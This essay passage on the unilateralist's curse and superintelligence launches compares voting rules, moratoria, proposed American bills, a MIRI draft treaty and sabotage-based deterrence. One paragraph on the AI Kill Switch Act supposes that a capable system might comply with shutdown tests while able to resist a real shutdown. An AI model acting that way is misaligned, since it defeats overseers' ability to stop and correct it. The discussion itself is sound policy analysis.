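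The principle doesn't forbid acting alone, and it restrains a person who wants to block a project as much as one who wants to start it. It doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a group can be free of bias and still make mistakes. Its effect also depends on how many people follow it. If only one of five naive developers resolves never to launch, the chance that somebody launches a project worth −1 falls only from 58 to 50 per cent.

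### Talking it over first

Bostrom and colleagues first consider the obvious remedy of having everyone share their data and reasoning. If five developers did this fully and acted on the average of their estimates, the error in that average would have a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. They would launch a project worth −1 only about 1 per cent of the time.

The developers would first have to know about each other, and they can't if their projects are secret. Some evidence is also dangerous to share. A scientist who has found a way to make HIV airborne can't ask the world's virologists whether to publish it without giving them the method. A full explanation of why a superintelligence is safe might likewise help a less careful company build one. Anthropic cut evidence from METR's published assessment for a similar reason.

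People can also read the same documents, argue for weeks and still disagree, because they started from different beliefs or want different things. Discussion can also make their judgments less independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in the working paper *Jury Theorems* that voters' competence and independence are in tension. Developers who learn from the same experts will know more, but they will tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a majority vote less reliable. Each developer could reduce this problem by recording its own estimate before the discussion starts.

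### Comply in action, defy in thought

If discussion fails, a developer can let somebody else decide. Bostrom and colleagues call this *moral deference* and summarize it as "comply in action, defy in thought". Suppose a chief executive believes that a launch would save millions of lives, but the other developers vote it down. She can go on believing this, publish her reasons and ask for another vote next year, but she doesn't launch. Keeping her opinion helps the group, because a later vote will be less useful if the losers have all adopted the winners' view.

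Deferring to others can mean acting against one's own best judgment, which may seem odd. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare their argument to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz held that people should normally accept another's authority if obeying makes them more likely to do what they have reason to do than deciding for themselves would. If a project is worth −1, a developer judging it alone is right 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of five is right 97 per cent. By Raz's test, the developer should obey the majority.

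The 2016 article describes several rules that a group could defer to. Under the simplest, only the tallest person may act, and they do so if they think the project is worthwhile. This removes the group's bias because height is unrelated to optimism. Developers could similarly let the oldest company decide, which would cut the risk of launching a project worth −1 from 58 per cent to 16 per cent. Letting the first company to finish decide would be just as simple but much worse, since that company may have finished first because it underestimated the danger. Even an arbitrary choice ignores what the other four companies know, and xAI is unlikely to let Google decide for it just because Google is older.

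A more acceptable rule is to defer to existing laws and customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone did so. In the early 2000s, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. Bostrom and colleagues think this agreement may have helped even though it had no legal force. But each journal still decided for itself, so a third could publish a paper that two others had rejected.

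There is little binding law on launching a superintelligence. The White House accord is voluntary, and a national law would bind only one country's developers. If the American and Chinese governments each decided for their own companies, the more favourable government would decide for the world, because its permission alone would allow a launch. If their errors were independent and like those in the model, the chance that at least one would permit a project worth −1 would be 29 per cent. An institution can also be biased, and deferring to a biased institution spreads its bias.

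Armstrong mentions an argument, in the tradition of the statesman Edmund Burke, that institutions and traditions hold collective wisdom that restrains dangerous tendencies. He adds that one needn't accept this philosophy to see that institutions adapt to past problems. Such adaptation is a good reason to trust drug regulators, who have seen many harmful drugs, but a weaker reason to defer to institutions about launching a superintelligence, since nobody has launched one yet.

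Where no suitable institution exists, people can create a procedure, as American microbiologists did when they paused one line of genetic research in 1974. The article's main suggestion is a majority vote among those able to carry out the project. An actor should press for such a vote, obey the result and encourage others to obey it. A company with a finished superintelligence would then be asking its closest rivals for permission. Some might refuse just to stop a competitor, so the vote would work better if it covered everyone's systems and took place before anyone knew who would finish first.

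The last rule needs no communication. An actor imagines a majority vote among everyone who could act, and goes ahead only if they expect it to pass. If every prediction is accurate, this works as well as a real vote. But a developer with only its own estimate will probably guess that others agree with it, and then the rule changes nothing. Suppose a project is worth −1, developers who oppose it never launch, and those who favour it but are in the minority wrongly believe half the time that most others agree with them. The risk of a launch is then 34 per cent. If the supporters make this mistake only one time in five, the risk is 16 per cent. A company considering a launch would therefore need real evidence of what its rivals think, and would have to avoid treating their silence as support.

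Bostrom and colleagues expect the best policy to be a mixture of these rules that depends on existing laws and on how easily people can communicate.

### How many should have to agree

A vote can require any number of supporters. The table compares the rules for five actors whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows the average gain per project if half of all projects are worth +1 and half are worth −1. Someone who knew every true value would gain 0.5 per project on average.

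| Rule | Bad project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) does not | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may launch | 58% | under 0.1% | 0.21 |
| Two must agree | 18% | 0.3% | 0.41 |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% | 0.34 |
| Three must agree (majority) | 3% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Four must agree | 0.3% | 18% | 0.41 |
| All five must agree | under 0.1% | 58% | 0.21 |
| All evidence pooled | 1% | 1% | 0.49 |

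Majority rule does nearly as well as pooling all the evidence, even though each actor only votes yes or no. Requiring a fourth supporter prevents about nine in ten of the bad launches that a majority would allow, but it blocks almost six times as many good ones.

The economists Sah and Stiglitz studied these rules in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), long before anyone named the unilateralist's curse. They assumed that members of an organisation want the same thing but can't fully share what they know, so each can only approve or reject a project. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, as it is for developers today. In a *hierarchy*, every level must approve. They found that a simple majority is best if people are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, and if a project chosen at random is worth nothing on average.

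Unanimity may also give less protection than the table suggests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that when voters think strategically, a unanimity rule can lead them to approve many bad proposals and reject many good ones. A developer's vote matters only if the other four vote for the launch, so a developer with doubts may conclude that they are mistaken and vote yes. Suppose each developer has evidence that is right 75 per cent of the time, good and bad launches are equally likely, and approving a bad launch is as harmful as blocking a good one. If everyone votes according to their evidence, a bad launch is approved about 0.1 per cent of the time. If everyone votes strategically, it is approved about 14 per cent of the time. Developers with the same aims could avoid many of these errors by comparing their evidence before they vote.

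### When one mistake is worse than the other

A bad launch could kill everyone, while a missed launch may only delay a benefit. Sah and Stiglitz give a condition for the best number of supporters to require, taking such differences into account. Suppose good and bad launches are equally common and each of five developers judges correctly 84 per cent of the time.

1. A yes vote is 5.3 times as likely for a good launch as for a bad one (0.841/0.159), and a no vote is 5.3 times as likely for a bad one.
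2. Opposing votes cancel out. Three votes to two leave odds of 5.3 to 1 that the launch is good, four to one leave 149 to 1, and five to nothing about 4,200 to 1.
3. The group should launch if these odds exceed the harm of a bad launch divided by the benefit of a good one.

A majority is therefore enough if the harm from a bad launch is at most 5.3 times the benefit of a good one. Above that, four should have to agree, and above 149 times, all five should. If the harm is more than about 4,200 times the benefit, they shouldn't launch even if they all want to.

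This assumes that the developers vote on whether the launch is likely to turn out well. If each developer already votes yes only when nearly certain of a good outcome, because a disaster would be so terrible, then requiring more yes votes counts the same danger twice. A voting rule should therefore specify which question the voters are answering.

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion for people who want different things. Weitzman, a Harvard economist, studied cooling the planet with reflective particles, which might cost only about $8 billion a year. He worried that the country that wants the most cooling could cheaply impose it on everyone. He called this country a *free driver*, in contrast to the *free riders* economists usually worry about, who leave others to pay for something useful.

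In his model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling. Each unit above that amount harms each of its citizens by λ, and each unit below it harms them by 1 − λ. If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, λ is 3/4. We can find the best voting rule by considering the effects of a small increase in cooling.

1. Suppose a share s of the world's people want more cooling. Each of them gains 1 − λ from one more unit, and everyone else loses λ.
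2. The total gain is s(1 − λ), and the total loss is (1 − s)λ.
3. The gain is larger exactly when s is greater than λ.

An increase should therefore need the support of a share λ of voters, here three quarters. Suppose five countries of equal size want 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units of cooling. Without any rule, the country that wants 10 units imposes them on everyone, and the losses add up to 22.5 (counting one citizen from each country), compared with 5 for no cooling at all. A majority vote would result in 3 units and a loss of 4.25, and the three-quarters rule in 2 units and a loss of 3.5.

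Weitzman chose the figure of three quarters somewhat arbitrarily, and suggested four fifths for more cautious people and two thirds for less cautious ones. He admitted that few international votes have been binding, and that he had no good answer to why countries would join. His result also requires everyone to weigh the two mistakes, launching too early and launching too late, in the same proportion. An elderly person hoping for a cure might weigh them very differently from a healthy young parent.

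His rule also makes it easy to reverse course, since a quarter of the voters can order less cooling. A launch can't be reversed, but while a company is still handing over control in small steps, a similar rule could let a minority restore a human approval step that the majority had dropped.

The two models set different voting thresholds for large groups. Suppose a bad launch is ten times as harmful as a good one is beneficial. If votes are independent evidence about a shared aim, a launch needs a majority of four to one among five voters but only 14 to 11 among 25, because a lead of three votes is equally strong evidence in both cases. If votes express conflicting interests, as in Weitzman's model, it needs 91 per cent however many people vote. A launch involves both differing judgements and conflicting interests, so a narrow majority of a large electorate could be strong evidence that the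 system works and still be a poor reason to impose it on everyone.

### Who gets a vote

One advantage of a vote among those able to launch is that they are fairly easy to identify. But, as with the thirty teams considered earlier, the most cautious may already have excluded themselves. Suppose six of nine companies oppose a launch. If four of the six stop development, the remaining five will approve it by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this problem may justify a wider electorate.

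They also describe a case in which two of the three actors able to carry out a project favour it, but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect are opposed. A vote among the three would approve it. In their working paper, they worry that the principle could make powerful groups more powerful. A criminal cartel is easier to break up if each boss will leave whenever he thinks it best, so society may be worse off if the bosses learn to respect a majority. If five AI companies agreed to settle the world's future by voting among themselves, that would be safer than each acting alone, but other people would have reason to object.

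A developer could also defer to experts. These could include researchers who know the technology well but have no company to launch it, and researchers who left the field because they thought it too dangerous. But somebody would have to decide who counts as an expert, and the developer could easily find experts who agree with it.

A worldwide vote would give everyone a say, but most voters would know little about the system. Their lack of knowledge matters less if their errors are independent. If 10,001 people each have a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but this drops to about 2 per cent if each person's chance is 49 per cent. The public therefore needs to be only slightly better than chance on average, but a widespread misconception could make the majority more likely to be wrong than right.

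Secret information is a harder problem, because outsiders can't judge evidence they haven't seen. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that those who have it could ask how the public would vote if it knew the same facts. A developer could do this, but it would have to predict what billions of people would think about facts they have never heard. Experts seem better placed to judge how likely a disaster is, and the public has the stronger claim to decide how much risk it will accept, so each group could vote on its own question.

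There is also a case for excluding from the vote some of those who can launch. Suppose one of five developers wants to vote but intends to ignore the result if it loses. The chance that somebody launches a project worth −1 then rises from 3 to 17 per cent. Excluding that developer, and requiring three of the other four to agree, leaves the risk at 17 per cent. The reason to exclude it is that it hasn't given up some of its freedom, as the others have. Losing its say in what they do might also persuade it to accept the result.

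### When the crowd follows one person

A majority is strong evidence only if its members have judged for themselves. Suppose nine researchers say that a system is safe because they all trust the same evaluator, and three others have examined it separately and disagree. If all twelve judgments were independent and each was right 84 per cent of the time, the odds would be more than 20,000 to 1 that the system is safe. But the nine are repeating one judgment, so there are only four, one for and three against, and the odds are 28 to 1 that the system is dangerous. It would be a mistake to call the three dissenters unilateralists because they are outnumbered.

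Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered which experts a layperson should trust and criticised simply siding with the majority. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that this is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's principle that opinions which aren't independent add nothing. A follower's opinion can be worth something if they chose carefully whom to follow. If nine researchers had each checked the evaluator's record before trusting it, their support would be some evidence that the evaluator was reliable, though it would be worth much less than nine separate examinations of the system.

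Estlund, in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, likewise argues that a shared influence doesn't automatically destroy independence. How often people follow the leader matters a great deal. Suppose each member of a very large group would be right 84 per cent of the time alone, but copies the same leader with some fixed probability. When the leader is wrong, about 59 per cent of members will still be right if they copy 30 per cent of the time, but only 42 per cent will be right if they copy half the time. The majority will follow the leader into error once members copy more than just over 40 per cent of the time.

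Under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin, a court that tried capital cases with 23 or 71 judges, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* explains this rule as a defence against someone who controls the court. A ruler who has bribed or threatened the judges will get a unanimous conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. One vote for acquittal suggests that the judges were free to disagree.

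The same calculation applies to a launch. Suppose five advisers are each right 84 per cent of the time, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the company has pressured them all into saying yes. If four approve and one objects, the odds are 149 to 1 that the launch is good. If all five approve, the odds are only about 42 to 1. Unanimous approval is weaker evidence than a four-to-one vote whenever the chance of pressure exceeds about 0.3 per cent.

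Cancelling every unanimous launch would still be a poor rule for a group this small. Five honest advisers would all approve a good launch 42 per cent of the time, whereas 23 judges with the same accuracy would all vote to convict a guilty defendant only 2 per cent of the time. The Sanhedrin's voting order is easier to copy. Its junior judges voted first so that they couldn't defer to senior ones, and a company could ask its junior safety researchers for their verdict before the chief executive gives one.

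### The case for acting alone

In *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, Hornbein (2020) argues that a general rule of conformity would do more harm than good. People already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of prison, and much progress has come from those who resisted it. In most areas, he thinks, the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the harms. He argues that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, the dangers are already well known, and that people who want to prevent something should argue about its specific harms.

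He has strong examples in Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands when most of the profession saw no need, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery in defiance of the law. Another is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. Bostrom and colleagues had added Galileo in their working paper but left him out of the 2016 article. In the working paper, they called it embarrassing that their principle seemed to require him to obey the Church and stop promoting the idea that the earth goes round the sun.

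Some of these cases fall outside the principle. Slaveholders weren't offering Tubman an honest estimate of the common good. Galileo's opponents may not have been offering one either, and it is unclear how many others could have done what he did. Semmelweis could have stopped if handwashing had harmed his patients. Petrov acted alone, but his decision made an irreversible disaster less likely, and a rule requiring several people to confirm an attack could have had the same effect.

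Daniel Ellsberg is a harder case. In 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Many officials had access to the documents, and most presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among those officials, he would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have voted for publication.

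They also question the historical record. People may remember the lone actors who succeeded better than those who failed, particularly if the successes were rarer but more spectacular. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm, the curse may still be real. Scholars in past centuries were probably too deferential to authority, so a bias towards acting alone would have brought them closer to the right balance. The working paper adds that humanity may have been lucky. Many separate gambles on science and invention amounted to one large bet that new knowledge would be beneficial, and that bet could have turned out well even if it was unwise.

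These explanations lead to different advice. If people were lucky, they should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting too much conformity, removing it could make things worse. In the basic model, five actors do best if each launches only when its estimate is above about 1.13. If social pressure already makes them this cautious, and they raise the threshold by the same amount again to comply with the principle, their chance of missing a project worth +1 rises from 5 to 58 per cent.

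Bostrom and colleagues think science has changed since Galileo's day. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so there may be little excess conformity left to offset. AI companies also reward people for being first. Their employees may still feel strong pressure to conform, but in a company that has spent years preparing a launch, that is pressure to go ahead. An engineer who wants to warn the public about a hidden danger is in much the same position as Ellsberg, and a vote limited to colleagues could block a warning that most people would want to hear.

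Hornbein's objection is therefore persuasive against a general habit of deferring, but weaker against a special rule for launches. The historical record can't include a mistake that ended history, so it is weak evidence of how often acting alone would cause one. The reply about Ellsberg also has a weakness, because anyone who wants to act alone can imagine an electorate that agrees. A developer eager to launch could assume the votes of all the sick people it hopes to cure, which would be harder to do if there were a real vote.

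## Requiring agreement before anyone builds it

A real rule would be safer than an imagined vote. It could weaken the unilateralist's curse by reducing the number of actors able to launch alone, improving their estimates, or giving the decision to a group. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop some of their own experiments and assess the danger together. No law required this, and everyone kept to the agreement for about seven months.

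### The moratorium that held

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT, and they wrote an open letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the moratorium covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The letter appeared that July. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. It ended after about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and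 agreed on safety guidelines for resuming the research.

The biologists had several advantages over today's AI developers. Grace, in a long study of the conference, notes that the technology was only a few years old, so few laboratories could defect. Berg's group asked for a pause in only a few kinds of experiment, and only until a conference could meet. There was also little money in the field yet. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, but Genentech, which set out to commercialise them, did not exist until 1976. A biologist who secretly broke the moratorium would also have gained little, because scientists earn credit by publishing, whereas a company could build a superintelligence and use it in secret.

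An agreement that everyone must keep is much more likely to hold when few parties are involved. If each laboratory has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its promise, there is a 95 per cent chance that five laboratories will all keep it, but only a 37 per cent chance that a hundred will. *Time* compares the moratorium with an appeal in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. That appeal failed at first because Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, published anyway.

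The experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than Berg's group had feared, so the moratorium probably delayed good research. But the delay lasted only a few months, and the scientists used the time to improve their estimates. A halt on superintelligence might have to last for decades.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. They came from the political left and right. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence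 Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In the organisers' own polling, reported in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64 per cent of people agreed and 5 per cent preferred the status quo.

The statement concerns development, which comes well before a launch. Acting that early makes sense if control passes to a system gradually, because a company can't lose control of a system it hasn't built. Preventing development also keeps the number of potential launchers at zero, instead of relying on five or ten of them to restrain themselves. But the statement isn't binding, and critics can fairly say it is too vague to become law. A legislature would have to decide what counts as a consensus and who certifies it.

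Suppose a consensus means that 90 per cent of experts put the risk of catastrophe below 10 per cent. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, only about half to three fifths put it that low. If experts' estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds with a standard deviation of 2, a consensus would require the median expert to put the risk below about 0.85 per cent.

1. A risk of 10 per cent has log-odds of −2.20.
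2. For 90 per cent of estimates to fall below that, the median must be 1.28 standard deviations lower, at −2.20 − 2.56 = −4.76.
3. This is a risk of a little under 1 per cent.

If research narrowed the experts' disagreement to a standard deviation of 1, a median of 3 per cent would be enough. A rule like this therefore rewards work that settles disagreements. No single holdout can block a launch, though a stubborn tenth of the profession could.

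Whoever picks the experts has much of the power. If 84 out of 100 approve, a government can get its consensus by replacing six of the sixteen dissenters with supporters. The second condition, public support, gives some protection against a packed panel, but it also adds a second veto. If scientists and the public judge independently and are each correct 84 per cent of the time, both would approve a launch worth −1 only about 3 per cent of the time, but at least one would block a launch worth +1 about 29 per cent of the time.

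A harder problem is that experts can't test a superintelligence before anyone is allowed to build one, so they would have to agree about methods instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest some conditions for ending a halt. Researchers would need a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (making an AI pursue what its makers intend) and an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a single monitored project to build it. These conditions are easier to check than "safely and controllably", though methods that work on weaker systems may not work on much stronger ones.

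### What the American bills would change

Congress had passed none of its main proposals for regulating advanced AI by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act is a bipartisan House bill (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

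| Bill | Main requirement | Effect on an American company |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | It decides for itself unless the government steps in |
| MONITOR Act | A licence before releasing an advanced model | It needs consent to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests and safety standards | It must submit to tests before internal use as well as release |
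| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems | It may run only what it can stop |
| Sanders's bill | No superintelligence, ever | It may not build one |

A company could launch a sovereign superintelligence without releasing anything to customers, by letting the system run the company's operations and act from there. A licence required only for releases would not cover this. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering it, because government evaluators inside the company would test models before the staff used them. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A rule of this kind addresses the gradual loss of control described earlier.

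Timing is the bill's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a project almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, and the companies expect to finish handing their research to AI in 2027 or 2028.

If companies could comply with the AI Kill Switch Act, it would forbid a launch by definition, because a system that its makers can reliably shut down has not been launched. Compliance would be hard to check, though, because a system smart enough to resist a shutdown might also be smart enough to shut down every time the switch is tested.

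All these bills raise the question of whether the approving body would stay independent. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards, because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent verification organisations, and much would depend on who chooses them. If each verifier wrongly passes a bad system 16 per cent of the time, a company that could try three would get a pass from at least one 40 per cent of the time, and the most favourable estimate would again decide. A White House task force has already told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

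State laws offer some protection if the federal regulator is captured. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that an earlier Senate draft would have overridden them, but none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. However, a strict state could then hold up something that everyone else had correctly judged safe.

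### Approval in one country

American law can't bind a Chinese company, but two international initiatives in November 2026 tried to cover developers in more than one country. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The alerts might improve developers' estimates a little, but any signer can still launch a superintelligence without the others' agreement.

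Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. So far his call binds nobody, and its effect will depend on whether the framework includes a power to refuse permission.

The basic model gives a rough idea of how much that power matters. Suppose the United States and China each have five developers, and that all ten developers and both governments make errors independently of one another.

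| Rule | Launch worth −1 goes ahead | Launch worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 82% | under 0.1% |
| Each government approves its own developers | 18% | 3% |
| Both governments must approve every launch | 2% | 29% |

National approval accounts for most of the reduction in bad launches and blocks few good ones. This is a strong argument for requiring it by law, even if no treaty follows. But without a treaty, the two governments are still in a unilateralist situation, because either can launch without the other's agreement.

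One more developer, in a third country with no approval rule, would raise the risk from 18 to 31 per cent under national approval and from 2 to 18 per cent under joint approval. The second increase would undo most of what the two governments had gained by agreeing. A treaty between the leading powers therefore needs some way to deal with everyone else.

### A treaty that begins with two vetoes

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and ignored the rest of the world, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore propose a treaty that would start with these two countries and press all others to join, with access to AI for permitted uses as a reward and sanctions as a threat.

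It regulates computing power because a government can measure it, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. The unit of measurement is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation.

1. Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP is illegal. This is lower than the current frontier was even in 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much.
2. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, who must both be at the site. Either can refuse.
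3. Smaller training runs need no permission.
4. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.

The last rule makes the first hard to evade. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. At that lower rate, an unmonitored cluster would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

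Better algorithms would undermine these limits. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22, and anyone could train it without permission. A single invention can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold. The draft therefore also bans some research, which its authors say is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top companies at around 5,000, so monitoring them is at least conceivable.

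The treaty would do well on the three tests. It would ensure that nobody had a system to launch, allow more time for better estimates, and give the eventual decision to a group, though a very small one. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council. Both would have to agree to every new measure, and either could overrule the treaty's technical staff.

Either government can therefore keep the halt in place alone, even if scientists agree that a particular design is safe. It could do so for decades, perhaps because it expected its rival to benefit more. The other could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of chips, and it would still face attack if it tried to build a superintelligence. Adding members would make the problem worse, as it does under any unanimity rule.

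An expiry date would not solve this by itself. If the halt lapsed unless every member voted to renew it, any one of them could end it, and the decision would again rest with the member who had the most favourable estimate. The draft has a better device for smaller decisions, which lets the head of the technical staff tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A treaty could treat objections to ending the halt similarly, by letting one member delay a launch for a year or two but requiring the support of several for a longer delay. This would limit the harm from a mistaken veto, though a year or two might not be long enough to persuade anyone.

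Any member state can ask for a surprise inspection, but the Council must approve it by consensus. As written, China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for blocked inspections. Satellites and informers would probably reveal a project with thousands of chips, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware and a new idea would be much harder to find.

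Secret projects also have many years to succeed. Suppose ten countries could each run one, with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of building a superintelligence undetected. Over twenty years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 per cent. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, it is 87 per cent. A long halt therefore needs extremely good enforcement, and world leaders might eventually have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the halt and building a superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues raise this possibility but do not resolve it.

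The most common political objection is that the monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse it, but they think the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their reply is persuasive as a comparison with an uncontrolled race, but less so about the end of the halt, when a single world project would build the superintelligence. The two governments overseeing that project would then hold much of the power the treaty had kept from companies.

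There are also doubts about whether a treaty is the right remedy and whether it has to come now. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues for a treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues far less fully that a treaty is the right remedy, or that it is needed now, than it does for the danger itself. Scher and colleagues do argue for acting early, because once an AI can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require far more intrusive monitoring. In November 2025, they thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. By August 2026, AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development,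 so the plan may already need tougher rules than it contains.

### Sabotage as a veto

As a last resort, the treaty allows a state with credible evidence that somebody is building a superintelligence to sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The state should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and it must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They want the threat to deter even the people most likely to launch a superintelligence under the curse, those who wrongly believe that a recklessly built one would be beneficial.

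States could make such threats without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the leading powers are already in this position, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage the attempt, first covertly and then, if necessary, by physically attacking its data centres. This might deter it from trying. The paper proposes ways to make the situation more stable, such as building data centres far from cities and making it clearer which projects would provoke an attack.

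In the model's terms, deterrence makes each state a spoiler even if no one has agreed to it. Suppose two governments can each launch a project worth −1, and each will try to sabotage the other's launch if it judges the project bad. Without sabotage, the chance of a launch is 29 per cent. If sabotage always works, the chance falls to 3 per cent, the same as if the two governments had agreed to launch only when both consent. If sabotage works half the time, the chance is 16 per cent.

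The threat depends on seeing the other side's project in time. A nuclear missile launch is easy to see, but an important advance in AI might be a change to some software, and the dangerous period might last only weeks. A state that attacks late may destroy a building but leave copies of the system elsewhere, and the researchers would still know how to make another. If control passes gradually from people to AI, there may be no obvious moment to attack. A state could also respond by hiding its data centres or moving them underground, which would make its rivals more nervous.

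Deterrence also blocks good launches. A government that fears domination has as much reason to sabotage a safe superintelligence in its rival's hands as a dangerous one, and possibly more, because the safe one would do what the rival wanted. States that used sabotage as a veto would therefore stop good launches more often than honest spoilers would.

One state can also start an attack alone, and nobody can undo it. Suppose three states watch a rival, and each has a 3 per cent chance a year of wrongly concluding that the rival is about to launch a superintelligence. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 60 per cent. The state with the most alarming estimate would decide whether there was a war, perhaps with a nuclear power. The treaty reduces this danger by setting out when force is acceptable, but its Council reviews an attack only afterwards, and the attacker may be one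 of the two members whose agreement the Council needs. Requiring a second state to confirm the evidence before anyone used force would help more, but it would take time that the defenders might not have.

### The Last Judge

A veto could also come after a team has finished designing a sovereign superintelligence, while it can still be stopped. Yudkowsky (2004) considered such a veto in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposed giving a superintelligence the goal of doing what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He proposed this partly to keep a few programmers from imposing their values on everyone else, since they "do not deserve, *a priori*, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

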